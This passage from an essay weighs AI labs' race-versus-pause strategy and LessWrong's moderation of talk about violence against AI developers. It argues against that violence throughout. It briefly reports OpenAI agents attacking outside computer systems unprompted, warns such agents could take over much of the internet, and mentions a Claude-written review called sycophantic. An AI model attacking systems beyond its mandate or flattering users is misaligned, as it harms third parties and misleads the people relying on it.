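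The usual defense, replaceability, is that if Anthropic had never existed, other companies would have hired its researchers and built similar models a little later. Anthropic had a chatbot ready in 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November anyway. This shows that one company's restraint may achieve little. It also limits how much influence Anthropic can claim, since OpenAI's progress did more to set the pace that year than Anthropic's caution.

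Whether joining the race is worthwhile depends on quantities that nobody has measured. In the earlier worked example, a year's delay cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. At that rate, a company whose entry brings superintelligence forward by six months adds about a quarter of a point to the risk, or 20 million expected deaths. Suppose the company has a 30% chance of reaching superintelligence instead of a more careless rival, and its system would be one point less likely to kill everyone. Joining then removes 0.3 points of risk, slightly more than the quarter point it adds. If the chance is only 20%, joining does more harm than good. The founders of a new company are badly placed to estimate this chance, because they stand to become rich and famous if they go ahead.

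Some critics object to the strategy regardless of the probabilities. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* describes a choice between a company whose product has a 90% chance of ending the world and one whose product has an 80% chance of taking it over, and suggests that helping the second looks like endorsing evil. The post mentions an online poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be 90% as brutal as their colleagues. Someone who believes in side constraints may refuse such work even if refusing makes things worse. The comparison with camp guards is unfair to people who think AI will probably turn out well, since a guard cannot believe that about a camp, but it is harder to dismiss for an employee who privately expects disaster.

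In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive began to argue for using the company's position to slow the field. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) are that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He fears that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposes that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits with their governments' help, and that those governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. This plan is quite close to Critch's pivotal process because it needs the consent of many institutions.

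Amodei also says he did not want a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom's advice to move fast and then pause near the end rests on the same idea. The argument is reasonable for laboratory research, but legislators and diplomats could have used a pause to start work on the inspections and agreements that Amodei now wants quickly.

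Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he asks why the industry should set its own speed. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and is preparing to go public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Altman and Musk both responded favorably to the proposal, which could mean that Anthropic's example is working, or that the largest companies prefer rules they helped write.

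Anthropic's lead is also small. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With a lead that small, Anthropic can delay for weeks, as it announced in November, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger. It needs governments for a delay that long, and it could have lobbied them without building frontier models. Anthropic's defenders would say that officials listen to it because it builds these models, and that only a developer can show what the newest systems do. This argument has some merit, although the nonprofit ControlAI, which builds no models, has also persuaded members of Congress to take the danger seriously.

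The case for joining depends on whether a careful company can make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will go well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. If that belief is wrong, a more careful developer only brings the same disaster closer. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. But the people who would have to reach that conclusion have spent years and billions of dollars acting on the opposite belief, and the company has already dropped one promise to delay dangerous work. Independent evaluators inside the company would make self-deception harder. As Amodei describes their role, they would check commitments, report incidents and help to assess the models, but Anthropic would still decide whether to stop.

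## Rules for discussing violence on LessWrong

Rob Bensinger joined an older argument about how openly people should discuss extreme means when he objected to making it shameful to discuss pivotal acts. Much of that argument has taken place on LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for people who want to reason better. Critch's criticism of pivotal acts and the list of eighteen reasons not to attack AI developers both appeared there. Members vote posts and comments up or down, and the total, called karma, shows how the forum received them. In 2012 Yudkowsky wanted moderators to delete talk of violence against real people. By 2026 the moderators preferred to leave most of it up and let members reject it in public. Both policies are meant to prevent violence, but they rest on different assumptions about what a frightened or angry reader learns from a discussion.

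### A question about tobacco executives

A post about tobacco, not AI, prompted the 2012 rule. *In which I ask an inappropriate question* pointed out that tobacco kills about 5 million people a year, more than cars and guns combined, and asked whether a strict utilitarian would see anything to gain from assassinating tobacco executives.

Most replies said no, largely for practical reasons. The companies would hire bodyguards and fill any vacancies. Opponents of smoking would go quiet for fear of seeming to support the killers. One commenter argued that people respond to violence by working out what the attacker wants and then opposing it, so the killings would undermine the taxes and advertising rules that do reduce smoking. But a couple of replies wondered whether attacks on property would work better. Another member called the post extremely inappropriate because a mentally ill reader might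 act on it.

The author withdrew the post after this discussion, though it is readable again. In December 2012 Yudkowsky proposed letting moderators delete anything that advocated or "asked about" violence against identifiable people or groups, along with replies that repeated the details. He made an exception for aliens and "hypothetical people on trolley tracks", so the usual examples in moral philosophy would still be allowed. The proposal also covered talk of breaking laws that the police actually enforce against middle-class people, such as the law against kidnapping.

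Yudkowsky thought that talking about violence makes it more likely and makes LessWrong look bad, and he noted that many other forums had similar rules without harm. The worry about appearances had some basis. One member described a friend who looked Yudkowsky up, found within minutes a thread about whether a utilitarian should side with a large number of Nazis against a small number of Jews, and soon lost interest.

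Yudkowsky also argued that discussing a proposed crime on the public internet does more harm than good whether the crime is good or bad. If it is bad, the discussion promotes a bad idea, and if it is good, the discussion exposes the plan. A member replied that people may not yet know whether the crime is good or bad, and may be discussing it to find out. Someone who is unsure whether violence is right should want as many people as possible to check their reasoning. This is a good objection to the argument as Yudkowsky stated it, but it doesn't account for the person whose murder strangers are discussing. Yudkowsky also noted that anyone identified in such a discussion could justly complain of being threatened.

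He complained that outsiders kept claiming his institute's warnings should lead to attacks on AI researchers, though nobody there had suggested it, and he wanted a clear rule to point to. When a member asked whether the rule would cover a discussion of compelling an AI researcher "by all means necessary" to keep their work from the military, he said it would.

### Members' objections

Many members disliked how much the case for avoiding the subject depended on appearances, because they had joined a forum where people were supposed to follow arguments wherever they led. One was troubled that the usual reasons given were that violence was bad publicity and that, even if it were justified, nobody should say so in public. A newcomer who read those reasons could reasonably wonder what members said in private.

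Others thought the rule would fail even as public relations. They argued that a special rule against advocating violence would make the forum appear to have a special problem with it, and that once moderators deleted some posts, readers might assume they approved of the rest. A student who had planned to give about $100 to Yudkowsky's institute wrote that Yudkowsky's dismissive replies to objections had put the gift in doubt.

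Members also could not tell what the rule covered. They asked about war, revolution, abortion, assisted suicide and blasphemy, which is a crime in many countries. One suggested imagining what the rule would have forbidden 50, 100 and 250 years earlier. A defender of the rule answered that an abolitionist society would have been sensible to stop its members from shouting in the town square about their plans to free slaves. That is true of plans, but the rule also covered arguments about whether such acts were right, and abolitionists had to make some of those arguments in public to change the law.

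Despite these complaints, most members who voted in a poll supported letting moderators delete posts about violence against identifiable people. One voter objected that the poll, like the rule, didn't distinguish advocating violence from asking about it. In *Meta deletion policy*, Yudkowsky then wrote down his informal rules for deleting all kinds of material, which several readers found ordinary.

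An anonymous LessWrong member raised a problem that no rule for deleting posts could solve. Many legal systems let people use force to stop someone from setting off a bomb, even if that person doesn't know they are about to do it. Suppose somebody tells a crowd, without good reason, that a stranger's phone will trigger a bomb, and the crowd attacks the stranger. Much of the blame falls on the person who gave the warning, though they never advocated violence. The member thought that people who say certain AI projects will kill everyone bear the same responsibility. The comparison gives those people a strong reason to be careful about their evidence. But the crowd has no time to call the police, while people who fear an AI project have years to lobby, sue and vote, and a speaker who recommends those actions gives listeners an alternative to violence.

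### Gwern's essay on slowing computer chips

An essay that LessWrong had hosted earlier shows how hard the line was to draw. In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked whether slowing the long trend toward cheaper and more powerful computer chips could delay advanced AI, in particular the emulation of human brains on computers. Gwern concluded that states could delay such AI by regulating chip production, but that terrorists could not delay it.

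During the December debate, a member asked whether the new rule would apply to Gwern's essay. Its conclusion favors regulation and gives a would-be attacker a reason to give up. But Gwern could not have reached that conclusion without asking whether violence would work, which is the kind of question Yudkowsky wanted to remove. A rule based on topic alone could therefore exclude some of the best arguments against violence.

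Some readers nevertheless read the essay as a defense of terrorism. One apparently left LessWrong over it, and another told Gwern that the opening did not make clear that he meant government action. Gwern had spent many hours studying terrorism and thought it so obviously useless that he saw no need to say so. He rewrote the summary to say that terrorism would not work, changed the title, and replaced the copy on LessWrong with a link to the new version. This was better than deleting the essay, because the argument stayed available and became harder to misread.

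### Why violence against AI laboratories is taboo

In 2023 a LessWrong member asked why violence against AI laboratories is taboo when it seems to follow from Yudkowsky's view of the danger, even if he does not advocate it. The member included cyberattacks and other kinds of disruption in the question. They pointed out that few people are pacifists, since most approve of having fought Nazi Germany, and argued that if preventing human extinction does not justify violence, it is hard to see what would.

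Some answers appealed to ordinary morality and law. One member noted that ethical vegans may regard factory farming as an atrocity, but people don't usually conclude that they ought to attack farmers. The questioner thought extinction was a special case because it would end morality along with humanity. Other members said that private violence is taboo because it is illegal. The questioner found this too simple, since laws can be unjust. The most popular answer used the argument from self-distrust, which holds that people who think they have found an exception are nearly always wrong.

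The questioner argued that someone who is almost certain of disaster should try anything with a chance of success. A commenter responded by asking where that person's remaining hope comes from. Suppose they give humanity a 2% chance of survival, of which 1.9 points depend on international agreements or more cautious companies and 0.1 points on someone crippling the laboratories by force. If an attack doubles the chance from force but cuts the chance from agreements and caution by a tenth, the total falls to 1.91%. The attack makes sense only for a person who expects more from violence than almost anyone in the thread did. The same commenter guessed that a very successful cyberattack might gain a week and set diplomacy back by years.

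Others thought the research might go underground, which would slow it down but make a race between hidden projects almost certain. Alternatively, a long violent conflict might lead both sides to build AI weapons with little concern for alignment.

A few replies questioned whether the discussion should take place at all. They argued that opponents of attacks on laboratories would not want to spread the idea, and that supporters would be foolish to discuss it on a public website. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument from 2012. Yet the thread also recorded clear reasons against violence that later readers with the same question could find.

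The thread also shows what members thought. LessWrong has separate votes for whether a comment is worth reading and whether the voter agrees with it. The most popular answer, which defended the taboo, scored 61 for agreement. The questioner's objection to it scored 4 for quality and −13 for agreement, so members rejected the view without punishing the person for expressing it. The questioner kept objecting, so the thread is better evidence that members disapproved of the view than that they changed the questioner's mind.

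### The policy in 2026

On May 25, 2026, about six weeks after the firebombing at Altman's home, Mikhail Samin published a criticism of LessWrong for allowing calls for violence. Samin, who runs two small AI safety nonprofits, had already complained on X, with a screenshot of heavily downvoted comments by a user who thought violence could help prevent an AI disaster. He disclosed that Oliver Habryka, the head of LessWrong's moderation, had responded to that complaint by banning him from everything Habryka could except LessWrong itself.

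Habryka answered with the fullest account of the policy so far. Members may advocate violence in general terms against fairly large groups, for example by arguing that it is time for a revolution, and other members can vote such comments down and explain what is wrong with them. Habryka would very likely delete a comment that invited people to join an attack at a particular place and time, and he would tell the police what he knew about its author. He had already stopped the user in the screenshot from sending private messages and expected to ask them to change their profile, which sought "cofounders" for cybercrime.

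He decides cases between these extremes individually. He finds the American legal test for incitement useful but does not treat it as binding. He would probably let volunteers use the forum to plan how to join the war in Ukraine. His general policy does not yet cover a comment that says a particular executive deserves to die but proposes no plan. This gap is significant because the person named has good reason to feel threatened even if nobody acts.

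Habryka's main reason for leaving general advocacy of violence visible is that everyone knows violence is sometimes justified. If a forum bans discussion of when it is justified, someone can easily decide that their own case qualifies and that others secretly agree. A person who posts the idea and gets dozens of downvotes and rebuttals learns, along with everyone reading, that the community really does oppose it. Habryka adds that people under threat usually most want to know about such posts. If members of another community called for violence against him, he would rather see it and take precautions.

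jimrandomh, a LessWrong developer, takes a similar view and doubts that anyone will persuade the forum's readers to commit violence, because the arguments against it are strong and plenty of members are eager to make them. The greater danger, on this view, is that visible censorship makes people think others are more sympathetic to violence than they admit. jimrandomh compares deleting a call for violence to destroying the footage from a police officer's body camera. Another commenter objected that a website can stop showing a comment without destroying it. That is true, and it means that a forum can remove a comment from public view and still keep the evidence.

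### Whom a violent reader might meet

Samin also thinks LessWrong's readers are unlikely to be persuaded, but he worries that people already willing to use violence will find each other. LessWrong is an obvious place to look for others who fear AI, and a pair or a group may be able to do more harm than one person. The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the number of people. Five people can form 10 pairs, and 20 can form 190. Even a comment that contains no plan gives a like-minded reader somebody to contact, and they can plan on another site.

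This was most of what remained in dispute once Habryka had explained himself. Samin apologized for misunderstanding the policy and welcomed the removals and reports. He still wanted LessWrong to stop people from using it to find partners, even if they did nothing more there. He suggested asking whether a sympathetic reader could use a post as a starting point for action. That test would protect a general debate about revolution. It is less clear whether it would protect the tobacco question, which identified a group of targets but offered no plan, so some of the vagueness that members complained about in 2012 would remain.

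Samin also doubts that an open forum shows what its members think. Publicly supporting violence can lead to legal trouble and a bad reputation, so people who privately approve will mostly keep quiet under either policy. LessWrong also automatically limits how often people can write if their recent contributions were downvoted, which makes it harder for them to have the long exchanges often needed to change someone's mind.

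How much a reader can learn from silence depends on how likely sympathizers are to speak. Suppose LessWrong has 1,000 active members, and a reader wants to know whether 1% or 20% of them approve of violence. If each sympathizer has a 2% chance of saying so openly, the chance that nobody does is about 82% if 1% approve, but only 2% if 20% do. Silence is then strong evidence that few members approve. If each has only a 0.1% chance of speaking, the figures are 99% and 82%, and the reader learns almost nothing from silence. If moderators delete every such comment at once, the reader sees silence in both cases and learns nothing from it. So Habryka is right that an open forum gives readers more information than a closed one, but if Samin is right about how cautious people are, the difference may be very small.

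Readers can learn more from the votes on comments that do appear, but they can also misread them. One commenter noted that a score of −50 could mean 50 points against and none in favor, or 1,000 against and 950 in favor. Habryka replied that LessWrong also shows the number of votes, which usually distinguishes such cases. But people also vote a post down because they find it badly argued or unwise to publish. *Death and Desperation*, a post about how to keep members of the community from committing violence, stood at −3 after five votes when a reader defended it. Samin's own post requesting stricter rules stood at −5. A stranger seeing only these scores could conclude that LessWrong disliked opposition to violence. The written replies are much better evidence, but a screenshot can leave out both the replies and the score.

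Habryka has encouraged anyone thinking of doing something crazy to post on LessWrong first and hear the counterarguments. Samin supports telling the police about people who seem to be planning violence, but he points out that, for honesty's sake, such an invitation should then mention the police. A warning might put off some people the discussion could help. It would put off fewer if it specified that moderators report plans and recruiting, since someone who only wonders whether violence is ever justified would then have little to fear.

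### Bans on activist forums

Stop AI and PauseAI are stricter. Stop AI's forum bans people for talk of violence, a rule the man accused of the firebombing had asked about. jimrandomh's comparison with body-camera footage fits PauseAI almost exactly, because a moderator there began deleting the man's messages after the attack. Samin suggests that LessWrong take comments off the public page but keep them in a moderation log or available to the police, which would also work for an activist group.

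A broad ban suits these groups better than it would suit LessWrong. They organize protests, and volunteers need to trust that the people beside them have not been arguing for arson. They have also promised the public to stay nonviolent, and that promise would be hard to believe if members were always debating on the groups' own forums whether to keep it. LessWrong organizes no protests, and people go there to argue about difficult questions.

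The ban protects the group better than it protects a possible victim. A person who learns not to mention violence may stay and hide his thoughts, or may leave for a place where people encourage them. Either way, the group loses an early warning, and the person misses the counterarguments. A moderator who refuses to host the discussion could still send the person a good essay against violence, which would take almost no effort.

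Broad bans can also punish people who have not called for violence. The Effective Altruism Forum, whose readership overlaps with LessWrong's, once suspended a user for a month for promoting violence. Another reader complained that the user's public comments had not urged anyone to commit violence. Moderators may have seen something the reader had not, but if they don't address such doubts, others may become reluctant to discuss topics like war or self-defense.

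The best policy for LessWrong is probably close to Habryka's but a little stricter. General arguments about violence should stay up, along with the replies to them. Moderators should remove recruiting, contact details attached to a call for violence, and calls to harm a named person, and leave a visible note explaining why. Readers would still see the community reject violence in principle, and people looking for partners in violence would have fewer ways to find them. Two such people could still recognize each other in a general debate, and only a complete ban on the subject could prevent that.

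### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Samin asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to look for evidence on LessWrong's policy and linked to the resulting review, calling it fairly sycophantic. *Does Permissive Moderation Reduce Real-World Violence?* firmly opposes leaving specific calls for violence online. It lists forums, such as 8chan, whose users went on to commit mass shootings, and finds almost no documented cases in which public counterargument dissuaded a would-be attacker.

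Neither finding is strong evidence about LessWrong. Many 8chan users cheered the killers on, whereas almost everyone on LessWrong disapproves when someone there calls for violence. People who give up the idea of violence after reading a good counterargument usually leave no record, so documented cases would be scarce even if this happened often. Interviews with people who had considered an attack and decided against it could provide some of the missing evidence.

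Better evidence about hidden sympathy would be fairly easy to get. Samin suggests a strongly anonymous survey of established members. Researchers who study embarrassing or illegal behavior sometimes ask each person to flip a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is truthful, but researchers can estimate the true share from the total. If 1% of members approved of violence, about 50.5% would answer "yes", and if 20% approved, about 60% would. With 1,000 replies, the margin of error on the share who approve would be about six percentage points, which is small enough to tell 20% from 1% but not 3% from 1%.

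An experiment could test Habryka's main claim. Researchers could show some readers a call for violence followed by its rebuttals, and show others the same thread with the call replaced by a deletion notice. They could then ask both groups how many members they thought secretly approved. If the second group guessed much higher, deletion would be creating the false impression that Habryka and jimrandomh fear. If the guesses were about the same, the main argument for leaving such comments up would be much weaker.

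Samin's worry is harder to study from outside, because people who meet through a forum plan in private. LessWrong's moderators could count how often someone who calls for violence then contacts other members, or hears from them, and publish the totals without names. Samin had reported private messages from the user in his screenshot, which hints that this happens. Even two or three cases of someone seeking partners this way would be a good reason to remove more comments.

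Counting attacks would take far too long to show which policy is safer. Suppose one policy led to an attack every 20 years on average and the other to one every 10 years. Over a decade, the safer policy would have about a 39% chance of at least one attack, and the more dangerous policy would have about a 37% chance of none.
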